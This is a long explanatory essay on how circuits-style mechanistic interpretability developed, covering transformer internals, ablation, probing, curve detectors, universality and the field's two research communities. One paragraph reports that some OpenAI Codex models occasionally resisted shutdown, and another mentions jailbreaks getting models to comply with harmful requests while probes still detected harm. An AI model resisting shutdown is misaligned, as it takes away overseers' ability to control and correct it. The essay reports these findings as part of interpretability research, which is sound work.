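# How circuits-style interpretability spread from a few small teams into mainstream machine learning

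## Neural networks, circuits and the groups that study them

Circuits-style interpretability explains an artificial neural network by finding the parts that compute a given behaviour and working out how they fit together. It took shape in March 2020, when six researchers at the AI company OpenAI published an essay about an image-recognition network in the online journal Distill. The work has since moved on to language models, and the field has taken the name "mechanistic interpretability", a term used in several senses. Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours in July 2025 that the field had grown to a couple of hundred people. Some of them work at the companies that train the most capable models, others at universities, nonprofits and startups.

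### Weights, neurons and training

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers in it. The input enters as a list of numbers and passes through a series of layers, each made up of many neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight and adds up the products. In a common design, it then replaces a negative total with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. With inputs of 1.0 and 0.5 and weights of 0.8 and −0.4, the activation is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. An earlier neuron excites a later one if the weight between them is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative. The Distill essay *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes the connections in the vision network it studies in these terms.

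A model's weights stay fixed after training, while its activations change with every input. Anyone who has the model can print out both, but, as Nanda put it, "we just don't know what any of it means".

The weights come from training. A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Take the unfinished sentence "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", and suppose for simplicity that each word is one token. The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. If the text continues with "basketball", the training loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave "basketball", which is 0.69 for a probability of one half and 0.11 for nine tenths. Training adjusts all the weights slightly to lower the average loss and repeats this an enormous number of times, without favouring an arrangement of weights that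 a person could understand.

### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design from 2017. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described transformers in a way that much of the later work adopted. The Bau Lab, David Bau's group at Northeastern University, assigns the paper as course reading and credits it with the idea of the residual stream.

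The residual stream is a running vector, one for each token. It starts as the token's embedding, a list of numbers that the model looks up for "Michael", for "Jordan" and so on: hundreds of numbers in a small model, tens of thousands in a large one. Each layer then "reads" the vector, meaning that it multiplies it by a matrix of weights, and "writes" to it by adding its own output. The stream does no processing itself. At the end it is simply a sum:

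$$x_{\text{final}} = x_{\text{embedding}} + \text{all attention outputs} + \text{all MLP outputs}$$

A last matrix, the unembedding, turns the final vector at "of" into one score per vocabulary token, and the model converts the scores into probabilities. (This leaves out a rescaling step between layers, as Elhage and colleagues did.)

A transformer with no layers would have to predict the next token from "of" alone. At best, it could reproduce how often each word follows "of" in ordinary text. Such statistics are sometimes useful, since "Obama" very often follows "Barack", but they are not enough here. To predict "basketball", the model has to move information about Jordan from earlier in the sentence to "of".

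Attention heads move information between tokens. A head at the position of "of" assigns weights to that token and the ones before it, say 0.7 to "Jordan", 0.2 to "sport" and 0.1 to the rest together. It computes a value vector from the residual stream at each token, $v_j = W_V x_j$, mixes these vectors according to the attention weights, $r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$, and adds $W_O r_i$ to the stream at "of". Two other matrices, $W_Q$ and $W_K$, determine the attention weights $A$. Researchers can therefore study where a head takes information from separately from what it does with that information, which makes heads much easier to study than they first look. Each layer contains several heads that run in parallel, and their outputs are added together. Each head works in a small subspace of the stream, often with 64 or 128 dimensions.

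An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer follows the attention layer. It contains the neurons described in the previous section, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions. An MLP layer works on one position at a time and cannot fetch information from other tokens. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has 96 attention layers alternating with 96 MLP layers.

A plausible route to "basketball" would then start with an early head copying "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". Early MLP layers, which Nanda compares to an approximate database, add facts about the man to the stream there, and a later head copies the sport to the position of "of". But Nanda warns that much else happens in parallel. For example, the word "Jordan" may raise the score of "basketball" by itself, and so may the fact that basketball is a common sport. Elhage and colleagues had much less success with MLP layers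 than with attention, so the very small models they analyzed had no MLP layers.

### Features, circuits and three numbers

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, such as a curve in a picture or the topic of a sentence. A circuit is a set of connected parts of a network that together carry out an identifiable computation.

In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) state the second definition formally. They treat the network as a graph $G = (V, E)$ of neurons and weighted connections, and a circuit as a subgraph $(V_C, E_C)$ with $V_C \subseteq V$ and $E_C \subseteq E$. Features are harder to define. Olah and colleagues identified them with directions, meaning particular combinations of neurons in a layer, the simplest being a single neuron. In their review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, Bereska and Gavves (2024) call the notion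 "central yet elusive" and prefer to define features as units that cannot be broken down further, whether or not a person would recognise them.

The oldest way to test whether a particular head belongs to the circuit for "basketball" is ablation, which means switching the head off, or replacing its output with an average, and seeing what changes. If we consider only two continuations, "basketball" and "baseball", and $d$ is the first score minus the second, the probability of "basketball" is $1/(1+e^{-d})$. In an invented example, the head contributes 2.0 to $d$ and everything else contributes 1.0, so $d = 3$ and the probability is 95%. Setting the head's output to zero lowers $d$ to 1 and the probability to 73%.

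However, the head may never output zero in normal use, so part of the drop could come from later layers receiving unusual input. Many researchers therefore replace the head's output with its average over many texts. If that average contributes 0.5, the probability falls only to 82%, and the head looks less important. Other parts of the network may also compensate for the missing head. If a later head had made up 0.8 of the missing 2.0 in the first experiment, the probability would have been 86%, and the experimenter would have underestimated the removed head's importance. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, an essay from December 2025, lists this "self-repair" as one reason complete reverse-engineering still looks far out of reach. Activation patching, a close relative of ablation, instead replaces an activation with one from a run on another prompt.

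A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's activations to detect a chosen property. Unlike ablation, it only observes the network and does not intervene in it. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* has an example with three neurons. If their activations average [0.8, 0, 0.35] over many texts about cats, researchers can treat that vector as the cat direction. A new text with activations [0.7, 0.1, 0.3] points almost the same way (the cosine of the angle is 0.99), while one with [0, 0.9, 0.2] does not (0.09). In real models the vectors have thousands of entries, and researchers more often fit the direction by regression on labelled examples. The probe's accuracy depends on those examples, so if they all concern pets, it may miss the cats in a zoology paper.

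Probes are older than the circuits programme, take little compute and are surprisingly effective. Nanda described an experiment in which his team gave models harmful requests inside jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's refusals. The models often complied, yet probes could still detect from the activations that the request was harmful. This is excellent news for people building monitors, but also a caution for those looking for circuits, because the information was present and did not bring about a refusal. A probe can show that a network represents something without showing what, if anything, the network does with it.

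### Who can look inside

All of these methods require access to the model's internal values. To ablate a head, a researcher has to run the network and overwrite part of the calculation midway, and to train a probe, the researcher has to record activations. A customer who uses a model through a website gets only text. The customer can vary the prompt and compare the answers, which Bereska and Gavves grant is practical for proprietary models, but this doesn't show the model's internal process.

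Open-weight models are important to this research because anyone can download and inspect their weights. Frontier models are the most capable of their time, and usually only the developer can inspect their weights. A model can be both, since a company could release the weights of a frontier model. Studying how a circuit formed also requires copies of the model saved during training. The programmer Simon Willison noted in 2025 that Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, was unusual among open-weight models in coming with these copies and its full training data.

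Frontier laboratories also lack inside access to their rivals' models. The research organisation Palisade found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even when the prompt gave shutdown absolute priority. Google DeepMind's researchers had traced similar behaviour in their own Gemini model to confusion over conflicting instructions, but wrote that they could not really investigate the Codex models, which are closed.

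### Team size and access

A team's size and its access to a frontier model are separate matters. The 2020 group was small and worked inside OpenAI, but its results on InceptionV1 did not depend on frontier weights, though it may have gained from being at OpenAI in other ways. InceptionV1 is an image model with around 10,000 neurons, which Distill described as "still on a scale that a group effort could attack", and the journal invited outsiders to join in through an open chat channel.

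| Group | Size | Models it can open up |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2020 | Six authors on the first essay | A frontier developer's, though it studied a public vision model |
| Anthropic | 25 authors on the 2021 paper; the team has kept hiring | Its own Claude models |
| Google DeepMind | More than one interpretability team | Its own Gemini models |
| University labs | Usually a professor and students | Open-weight models, as a rule |
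| Nonprofits | Usually small | Open-weight models, as a rule |
| Goodfire | A startup with large investments behind it | Open-weight models, and partners' models by agreement |

Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, has moved from studying small models to studying commercial ones. Its first transformer paper dealt with models of at most two layers, which a university could have trained. The paper had 25 authors, though some of them contributed infrastructure. Its later work analysed Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku. In a job advertisement, Anthropic's *[Expression of Interest] Research Manager, Interpretability*, the company says it believes that the most important AI research "will be big science". Google DeepMind's team is also open about its advantages (frontier models, their training data, a lot of computing power) and chooses some projects because outsiders are less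 well placed to do them.

Goodfire is outside the large AI labs but well funded. It was less than a year old when it raised $50 million from investors including Anthropic, according to SVDaily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025). By its own announcement, it raised a further $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Few university labs have budgets that large. But when Nick Cammarata, one of the six OpenAI authors from 2020, published an audit of a language model's neurons at Goodfire in October 2026, he used Qwen3-32B, which any university could have downloaded because it is open-source, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*.

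A lab team is an interpretability group inside a company that trains frontier models, and the wider field is everyone else. People often cross between the two. Cammarata went from OpenAI to a startup. Nanda, who worked at Anthropic before Google DeepMind, also supervises researchers outside the company through MATS, a mentoring programme. One of them, Andy Arditi, led a well-known paper on how models refuse requests and, by Nanda's account, did "basically all the actual work". The fairest way to assign credit is by where people worked when they did the research, though some papers will still belong to both groups.

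### Timeline

- **March 2020:** Olah and colleagues at OpenAI publish *Zoom In*.
- **2021:** Former OpenAI staff found Anthropic; Contrary Research lists Chris Olah, the first author of *Zoom In*, among the co-founders.
- **December 2021:** Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic publish *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*.
- **October 2023:** *Towards Monosemanticity* appears in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*.
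- **April 2025:** Goodfire raises $50 million.
- **September 2025:** The journal Transactions on Machine Learning Research publishes *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), with contributors from universities, nonprofits and companies.
- **December 2025:** Google DeepMind's team publishes *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.
- **October 2026:** Cammarata publishes *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* at Goodfire.

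## The first claims about features, circuits and universality

In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues made three main claims: features are the basic units of neural networks, weights connect features into circuits, and similar features and circuits form in different networks. They called the claims speculative and deliberately stated them strongly. They modeled them on three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims are still part of biology, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong.

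The first claim is that a typical neuron, or some other direction in a layer, responds to a property that a person can name. The claim would be false if neurons that seem to detect curves usually responded to something that merely accompanies curves. Some researchers believed roughly this in 2020, because they had evidence that vision networks rely mostly on texture or on patterns that people cannot perceive. The claim is hard to refute outright, since a researcher who can't interpret a neuron can always suppose that a different direction would be interpretable. Olah and colleagues already knew of one neuron that fit the claim poorly, because it responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

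The claim about circuits is easier to test, because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what editing its weights will do. A wrong prediction counts against the explanation.

Universality, the third claim, would fail if networks trained on the same task regularly solved it in different ways. Olah and colleagues thought circuits research could continue even then, but researchers would have to focus on a few socially important models and hope that these stopped changing every year.

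### Reading a curve detector from its weights

Researchers often looked at the weights in a vision network's first layer, where the inputs are the red, green and blue values of pixels, but rarely at the weights in later layers. Olah explained in a 2021 80,000 Hours interview, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, that a weight between two neurons means little until researchers know what both neurons respond to. The OpenAI team therefore studied the neurons first, and then the weights between them.

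InceptionV1 has ten curve detectors in layer mixed3b. Each responds to curves at its own orientation, with a radius of around 60 pixels. Their main inputs are simpler curve and line detectors in earlier layers. InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so it applies each neuron at every position in the image. The connection between an early curve detector and a later one is therefore a 5 × 5 grid of weights, one for each nearby position.

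Take a later neuron that detects arches. In the grid that connects it to the early arch detector, the large positive weights themselves form an arch, and the weights around them are zero or slightly negative. In the grid that connects it to the early detector of the opposite curve, a cup, the weights along the arch are negative. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the arch covers five positions, with weights of 0.5 from the early arch detector and −0.5 from the early cup detector:

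- An arch in the image makes the early arch detector fire at 2.0 in all five positions, and the total is 5 × 0.5 × 2.0 = 5.0.
- A cup makes the other early detector fire instead. If it also fires at 2.0 in all five positions, the total is −5.0, which the neuron replaces with zero.
- Scattered fragments of arches, of which only one falls in the right place, give 1.0.

So the neuron responds to small curves that line up along a larger curve. Detectors for other orientations have the same pattern of weights, rotated, so one explanation covers the whole family. Olah said this reduces how much needs explaining in the curve circuits by a factor of 50.

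The account is slightly simplified. InceptionV1 computes many of these connections in two steps, and Olah and colleagues multiplied the two sets of weights together, ignoring that the network sets negative values to zero in between. They also left many smaller weights unexplained.

Deeper in the network, the same method explains a car detector. Its weights are positive from window detectors at the top of its field of view and from wheel detectors at the bottom. A circuit for dog heads spans four layers. It has separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing heads, which inhibit each other, and ends in neurons that respond to both. In the 2020 talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah reported that when the team removed the detector for right-facing heads and necks from this part of the network, the network misclassified animals facing right, as expected if the explanation were correct.

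### How good was the evidence?

The team made a much more thorough case for curve detectors than for most neurons. One method, feature visualization, starts with a noisy image and repeatedly adjusts it to make a chosen neuron fire more. Everything in the final image is there because it raised the activation, so the method separates what causes the neuron to fire from what only correlates with its firing. For curve detectors, the result was always a curve. The team also rotated photographs and found that as one curve detector gradually stopped firing, the next one started.

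*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) then examined one of the ten neurons in detail. Nick Cammarata labelled over 800 image patches by hand as curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves or unrelated images, without seeing how strongly the neuron had responded to them. Nearly all the patches that made the neuron fire strongly were curves. However, it fired in only 11% of cases, usually weakly, and most of the curves in the dataset seemed to produce little or no response.

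The team argued that strong activations matter more because they have more effect on the rest of the network. When they weighted each level of activation by its contribution to the neuron's average output, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55%. They believed much of the remainder came from labelling errors, since Cammarata had begun to see afterimages and may have missed subtle curves. To support this, they made pictures of whatever would most excite the earlier neurons responsible for the firing, and these pictures contained curves. Pictures generated from the network's own neurons are suggestive, but they are weaker evidence than fresh labels from other people would have been.

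Artificial drawings gave clearer results, with simple curves raising the neuron's activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average. But tiny changes in a drawing's orientation or curvature could move the activation by several standard deviations, so the detectors are fragile.

The most convincing test was to build the circuit by hand. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues wrote a small program that set the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers, using only their understanding of the algorithm. The handmade curve detectors approximated the trained ones across a range of radii and orientations. This would have been hard to do with a badly mistaken account of how the detectors work, although the match was inexact and the comparison used artificial curves.

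The ten curve neurons left gaps between their preferred orientations, and neurons that respond to two orientations only partly filled them. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reported curve-detecting features in those gaps that were not among the known curve neurons. This supports Olah and colleagues' decision to define features as directions rather than single neurons.

All this took months, though the team had expected it to take a week. Most neurons got much less attention. Olah said in the 2020 talk that the team, by its own judgement, understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons "quite well", including about 80% of those in early vision. A year later, he told 80,000 Hours that the largest circuit anyone had carefully understood contained about 50,000 parameters, while the largest language models had hundreds of billions.

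### The trouble with saliency maps

A more common way to explain an image classifier was the saliency map, which highlights the pixels that most influenced its answer. In a simple version, the researcher calculates how much a slight change to each pixel would change the score for "dog". This works poorly when the score has levelled off. For example, if the score is $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ and the pixel values $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both 1, a small change to either leaves the score at 1. The map would give both pixels zero importance, even though setting both to zero would reduce the score to zero.

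Real networks contain many such bends. Olah told 80,000 Hours that this makes it very difficult to ask rigorously which parts of an image were important. Olah thought it might make more sense to ask whether the maps help people predict what a model will do. Even a good map would only give a location. If it highlights a dog's head, the network may have responded to its shape or only to the fur.

Researchers studying circuits made falsifiable claims about a few neurons instead of trying to explain a whole decision at once. Olah hoped this would also answer the sceptics in machine learning, including a respected colleague who had called all interpretability research "bullshit".

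### Ten researchers and a journal

Few people did this work. OpenAI's Clarity team had five members in 2020, including Olah. By Olah's count, about ten researchers at several institutions were working on circuits projects, and about 20 people were active in the project's chat channel, which had more than 300 members. The interviewer for 80,000 Hours guessed in 2025 that "probably a handful of people" had worked on the subject five years earlier, which is about right for the OpenAI team but too low for the whole group. Distill's thread of articles lists nine authors.

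A paper on ten neurons would have been an odd submission to another journal, but Distill invited short articles on single circuits and families of features, with critical commentary by experts in neighbouring fields. Its articles could also be interactive. Readers of *Curve Detectors* could click to switch between the images that excited a neuron and pictures of what in each image had excited it, and could reproduce the figures using the notebooks provided. A separate OpenAI website, Microscope, let anyone look up individual neurons in the model, so outsiders could check claims about them.

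On 2 July 2021, Distill began a one-year hiatus that its editors said they might extend indefinitely (Distill, 2021). Olah, who had helped found the journal, and Cammarata both helped draft the announcement. The volunteer editors had burnt out. They had spent 50 hours or more on some early articles, often coaching authors whose work they also had to accept or reject. They had also concluded that a journal's approval did little to change how institutions regarded unconventional articles, and they recommended that most authors self-publish.

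Olah led OpenAI's interpretability team until December 2020, then left to help start Anthropic. Dario Amodei recalled in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that he and Olah decided to apply interpretability to language when they founded the company. Anthropic published the results on its own website, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a talk on the field's history, dates the switch from Distill to December 2021. Not everyone in the Distill group moved. Of the six people who wrote *Zoom In*, only Olah also co-wrote Anthropic's first transformer paper.

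### Splitting an attention head in two

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* addressed the problem Olah had described in vision networks, that weights are meaningless until one knows what they connect. Elhage and colleagues avoided interpreting the intermediate neurons by studying transformers so small that they could multiply the weights together from input tokens to output tokens.

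Two formulas describe a head. Leaving out a constant scaling factor, the attention weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$ is

$$s_{ij} = x_i^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, x_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik}}}$$

The head then adds to the residual stream at position $i$

$$h(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

The matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ appear only as the product $W_Q^{\top} W_K$, and $W_O$ and $W_V$ only as $W_O W_V$, so a researcher can treat each product as a single object. Elhage and colleagues called the calculation built on the first product the QK ("query-key") circuit and the one built on the second the OV ("output-value") circuit.

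In a model with one attention layer and no MLP layers, each $x_j$ is simply a token's embedding, if we ignore information about position. Multiplying by the embedding matrix $W_E$ and the unembedding matrix $W_U$ then gives two tables with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary:

$$\text{QK: } W_E^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K W_E \qquad\qquad \text{OV: } W_U W_O W_V W_E$$

The QK table shows how strongly one token attends to another. The OV table shows how an attended token changes the score of every possible next token. For example, in "keep … in mind", a head at "in" can attend back to "keep" and raise the score of "mind".

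This arrangement leads to a predictable error. Suppose a head attends to "keep" with a weight of 0.5 from both "in" and "at", and its OV table has 4 for the effect of "keep" on "mind" and 3 for its effect on "bay". The head then adds 2.0 to the score for "mind" and 1.5 to the score for "bay" in both cases. This helps the model predict "keep in mind" and "keep at bay", but it also makes "keep in bay" and "keep at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues found many such errors by reading the tables. They did not measure how much the errors reduced the model's accuracy.

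Most heads in one-layer models copied earlier tokens. Some did so in ways that make sense only if one knows how the model divides text into tokens. For example, the name "Ralph" may be a single token after a space but two tokens, "R" and "alph", at the start of a paragraph. A head at "R" can attend back to an earlier "Ralph" and predict "alph".

Since each table has about 2.5 billion entries for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, Elhage and colleagues also wanted a summary number for copying. They used the eigenvalues of the OV table. A vector $v$ is an eigenvector of a matrix $M$ if $Mv = \lambda v$, and a positive eigenvalue $\lambda$ means, roughly, that a group of tokens raises its own scores. By this measure 10 of the 12 heads in one model were copying heads. The measure can mislead, as the authors acknowledged. For instance, the matrix

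$$M = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & -3 \\ 2 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

has eigenvalues of 1 and 2, both positive, but its top-left entry means that the first token lowers its own score.

Fixed tables of tokens can't fully describe a model with a second attention layer, because a head in that layer can use what earlier heads have written to the stream when it computes its queries, keys or values. Elhage and colleagues found that this allows a more powerful kind of copying, done by heads they named induction heads. They claimed to understand even the one-layer model only as one understands a very large database, in that they knew how it worked but nobody could hold all of its contents in mind.

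### Universality and the clock

The original evidence for universality was thin. Olah and colleagues had seen curve detectors, and detectors of the boundary between coarse and fine patterns, in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a residual network, all of which are vision networks. They had also seen a couple of low-level features recur in networks trained on photographs of places instead of the objects in ImageNet, the usual dataset. They called this evidence "anecdotal". In 2021, Olah spoke about universality with much more confidence, telling 80,000 Hours that different networks learned the same weights between the same neurons. But networks that all learn from photographs may well need curve detectors, so early vision is a fairly easy test of universality.

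Modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock face, is a harder case for universality. *The Clock and the Pizza*, a 2023 paper, found that small networks trained on this task did not all use the same algorithm.

The first is called the Clock. With twelve numbers, each number $a$ corresponds to an angle of $30a$ degrees. To add 9 and 5, the network in effect adds 270° and 150° to get 420°, which is the same as 60°, or 2 o'clock. The calculation requires multiplying sines and cosines, because $\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$.

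The Pizza algorithm starts from the same circle but takes the midpoint between the two numbers. The midpoint of 9 and 5 lies on the line through 1 and 7 on the clock face, as does the midpoint of every other pair that adds up to 2 on the clock, such as 0 and 2. The network can therefore find the answer from the line on which the midpoint lies. The method fails for opposite numbers such as 4 and 10, whose midpoint is the centre of the clock, so a network needs to combine several circles on which the numbers are arranged differently. Other networks in the study used more complicated procedures.

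This refutes the strongest form of universality, at least for circuits. The two algorithms share a feature, the position of a number on a circle, but compute with it differently. Olah had told 80,000 Hours that the most remarkable part of universality was the recurrence of circuits, which fails here. These networks are tiny and their task has several neat solutions, so the result does not show that curve detectors are unusual. It fits a possibility that Olah and colleagues had allowed for in 2020, that some lessons carry over between models and researchers have to learn others afresh.

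If university researchers find a circuit in an open-weight model, the finding applies to a closed model only to the extent that the two models have learned the same solution. People outside the frontier laboratories usually cannot check how far this is true.

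## The meanings of "mechanistic" and the two research communities

Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish circuit analysis from saliency maps, but other researchers soon used it more loosely. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe four uses:

- In the narrow technical sense, research is mechanistic if it finds causal mechanisms inside a model that explain at least part of how the model gets from input to output.
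- In the broad technical sense, any description of a model's activations or weights is enough.
- In the narrow cultural sense, the term covers whatever one particular community produces. That community formed around the circuits work and the AI safety movement.
- In the broad cultural sense, it covers all interpretability research, especially on language models.

To decide who belongs to the community, Saphra and Wiegreffe look at how a paper's lead authors entered the field. They contrast people who came through circuits work or AI safety with people who have close ties to the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main society for natural language processing (NLP) research.

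### Sorting six papers

Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) studied induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. Meng and colleagues (2022) introduced ROME, which edits the weights of one MLP layer to change a single fact, for example making a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Voita and colleagues (2019) removed attention heads from a translation model and found that translation quality depended mostly on a few specialised ones.

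Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, trained probes to predict the coordinates of cities from language models' activations. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, did the same with much larger models and also intervened on single neurons. Ribeiro and colleagues (2020) published CheckList, a set of behavioural tests that use only a model's inputs and outputs.

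| Paper | Narrow technical | Broad technical | Narrow cultural | Broad cultural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olsson and colleagues | Yes, but not end to end | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meng and colleagues (ROME) | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Yes |
| Voita and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Liétard and colleagues | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Gurnee and Tegmark | Only the neuron experiments | Yes | Probably | Yes |
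| Ribeiro and colleagues (CheckList) | No | No | No | Only if behavioural tests count as interpretability |

Voita and colleagues ran causal tests inside a model three years before the induction-head paper, but few people would call their work mechanistic interpretability in the cultural sense. The two probing papers mostly use the same method, but probably only one of them counts as mechanistic interpretability in that sense.

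The oddest case is ROME, which Nanda lists with probing under "Non-MI Techniques" in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*. The same glossary recommends activation patching as a core technique of mechanistic interpretability. But Meng and colleagues used activation patching to find the layers they edited, and Nanda even credited them with the technique, though others had used it first. Nanda's criterion was that mechanistic work "feels distinct" in its culture and research taste. A more precise defense of the split could be that ROME is a tool for changing models rather than explaining them.

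Some researchers have proposed a stricter technical definition, under which an explanation must cover the complete causal path from input to output. Induction heads don't meet this definition. If a model reads "ABABA" and predicts "B", an induction head explains only one step. A complete explanation would also cover how the model recognises a repeating two-token pattern and how it gets from attending to the earlier "B" to predicting another one. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that most early circuits work wouldn't meet the definition either.

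*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) also favours end-to-end explanations. Under its definition, an explanation must concern the model itself, refer to real entities inside it, make testable predictions and trace a continuous causal chain. A companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), says this definition follows Olah and colleagues and Olsson and colleagues, though the latter group's induction-head paper would not meet it if the causal chain has to be complete. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the field still has no shared formal definition of a "mechanistic description".

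### The older community

In 2016, four years before *Zoom In*, NLP researchers were already publishing analyses of the linguistic structure inside neural networks. They mostly studied LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time, and trained probes to find what grammatical information the activations contained. Others looked for meaningful neurons. In 2017, Alec Radford and two colleagues at OpenAI found one that tracked whether a product review was positive or negative, so a company lab contributed to this older line of work too.

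When transformers became dominant, researchers began studying their attention weights. In 2019, several groups found heads in BERT, a language model from Google, whose attention patterns matched grammatical relations. Critics soon replied that a large attention weight on a word doesn't show that the model's answer depends on that word. The dispute produced the paper *Attention is not Explanation* and a response, *Attention is not not Explanation*, which Wiegreffe co-wrote.

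The NLP interpretability community emerged before the vision work on circuits, although Kowalska and Kwaśnicka describe it as emerging afterward. The first BlackboxNLP workshop, in 2018, immediately became one of the most popular workshops at any ACL conference. In 2020, the ACL's main conference added a track for interpretability and analysis.

Olah's group could easily have overlooked the earlier NLP work, because in 2020 machine learning researchers still treated language largely as an application. Saphra found that at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, over three times as many papers mentioned the main computer vision conference as mentioned any ACL (computational linguistics) conference. Circuit analysis was new in computer vision, but according to Saphra and Wiegreffe, its goals and methods in language continued what NLP researchers were already doing.

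### The newer community

Many of the people who took up circuits work on language models came from outside NLP, and some from outside machine learning. They joined because of arguments that language models might threaten humanity's existence and that understanding the models could reduce the danger. Until mid-2023, they shared most of their results on blogs and forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, on Discord and Slack, or at invitation-only workshops. Some people in the AI safety movement argued against publishing, for fear of speeding up dangerous capabilities.

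As a result, many NLP researchers didn't know the newer community existed, and members of that community may have taken the researchers' absence from the forums for a lack of interest. Popular guides to mechanistic interpretability made this worse by starting their reviews of work on language models in 2021 or 2022, so a newcomer could learn the field from them without reading any of the older work.

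Some researchers complained after the newer community started publishing at academic conferences. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, wrote in 2023 that one paper failed to engage with about five years of research on its topic. Jacob Andreas joked that it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again".

Similar criticism came from within the AI safety movement. *EIS V Blind Spots in AI Safety Interpretability Research*, a post on the Alignment Forum, accused the community of having "reinvented, reframed, or renamed" several lines of research. Its author had often heard people advise junior researchers not to spend much time on the literature. In the post's best example, the community wrote about "polysemanticity" and "superposition" while others had studied similar problems for years as "entanglement". The post also likened circuits work to program synthesis, the automatic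 writing of programs. A commenter objected that "reinventing" was far too strong a word in that case, which seems right, since work on similar problems is not necessarily duplicate work.

### Probing: an old question with a new answer

NLP researchers worried early on that a successful probe might have learned the task itself, instead of reading the answer from the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check. For a probe that identifies parts of speech, the researcher gives each word in the vocabulary a random tag and trains a second probe to predict these made-up tags. The language model never learned them, so any success should be the probe's own. The measure is

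$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one kind of probe scored about 94% on real tags and 74% on random ones, a selectivity of only 20 points. But other tests in the paper suggested that this probe was unusually bad at learning tasks by itself, so the paper questioned whether a control task isolates what the probe has learned. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel et al., 2020) had raised a different objection. In a control task, "love" is always a noun or always a verb, so the best strategy is pure memorization, which is unlike real language. NLP researchers had developed both the control and serious criticisms of it before most of the newer community's probing papers appeared.

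The two geography papers show what changed. Liétard and colleagues trained probes to predict the coordinates of 3,527 cities from the representations in BERT, GPT-2 and other models. As a control, they shuffled the coordinates among the cities and retrained the probes. The probes trained on the true coordinates clearly beat the controls but were still wrong by 2,500 to 5,000 kilometres on average. The newer models did no better overall than Word2Vec, a much simpler method from 2013. The researchers concluded that the models had learned only limited geography.

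Gurnee and Tegmark asked the same question about Llama-2, Meta's open-weight model, using almost 40,000 places. In the largest version, their probes explained 91% of the variation in the coordinates ($R^2 = 0.91$). They attributed Liétard and colleagues' earlier result to model size. The largest model in that study had 345 million parameters, about 200 times fewer than the 70 billion in the largest Llama-2.

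They also tested whether the probe had only learned where each country is. When they left a whole country out of the training data, the probe tended to place it in the right direction relative to other countries but not at the right spot. In a separate experiment on dates, fixing the activation of one neuron changed which decade the model gave for a song, a film and a book. The question and the basic method were old, but the scale, the answer and some of the tests were new.

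However, their controls missed something. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, predicted the coordinates from the spelling of the place names alone, using short sequences of letters, and reached an $R^2$ of 0.61 for the world. That left 0.39 to explain, of which the best probe captured

$$\frac{0.91 - 0.61}{1 - 0.61} \approx 0.77$$

The world map result therefore holds up. For New York City, predictions from spelling alone scored 0.33, while the published probes scored 0.22 to 0.36, so the published scores may reflect only borough names and street numbers. The 2019 worry was sound, but the 2019 control, shuffling the coordinates, would not have exposed this problem because it also breaks the link between a place's name and its location.

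### Attention heads: a new kind of explanation

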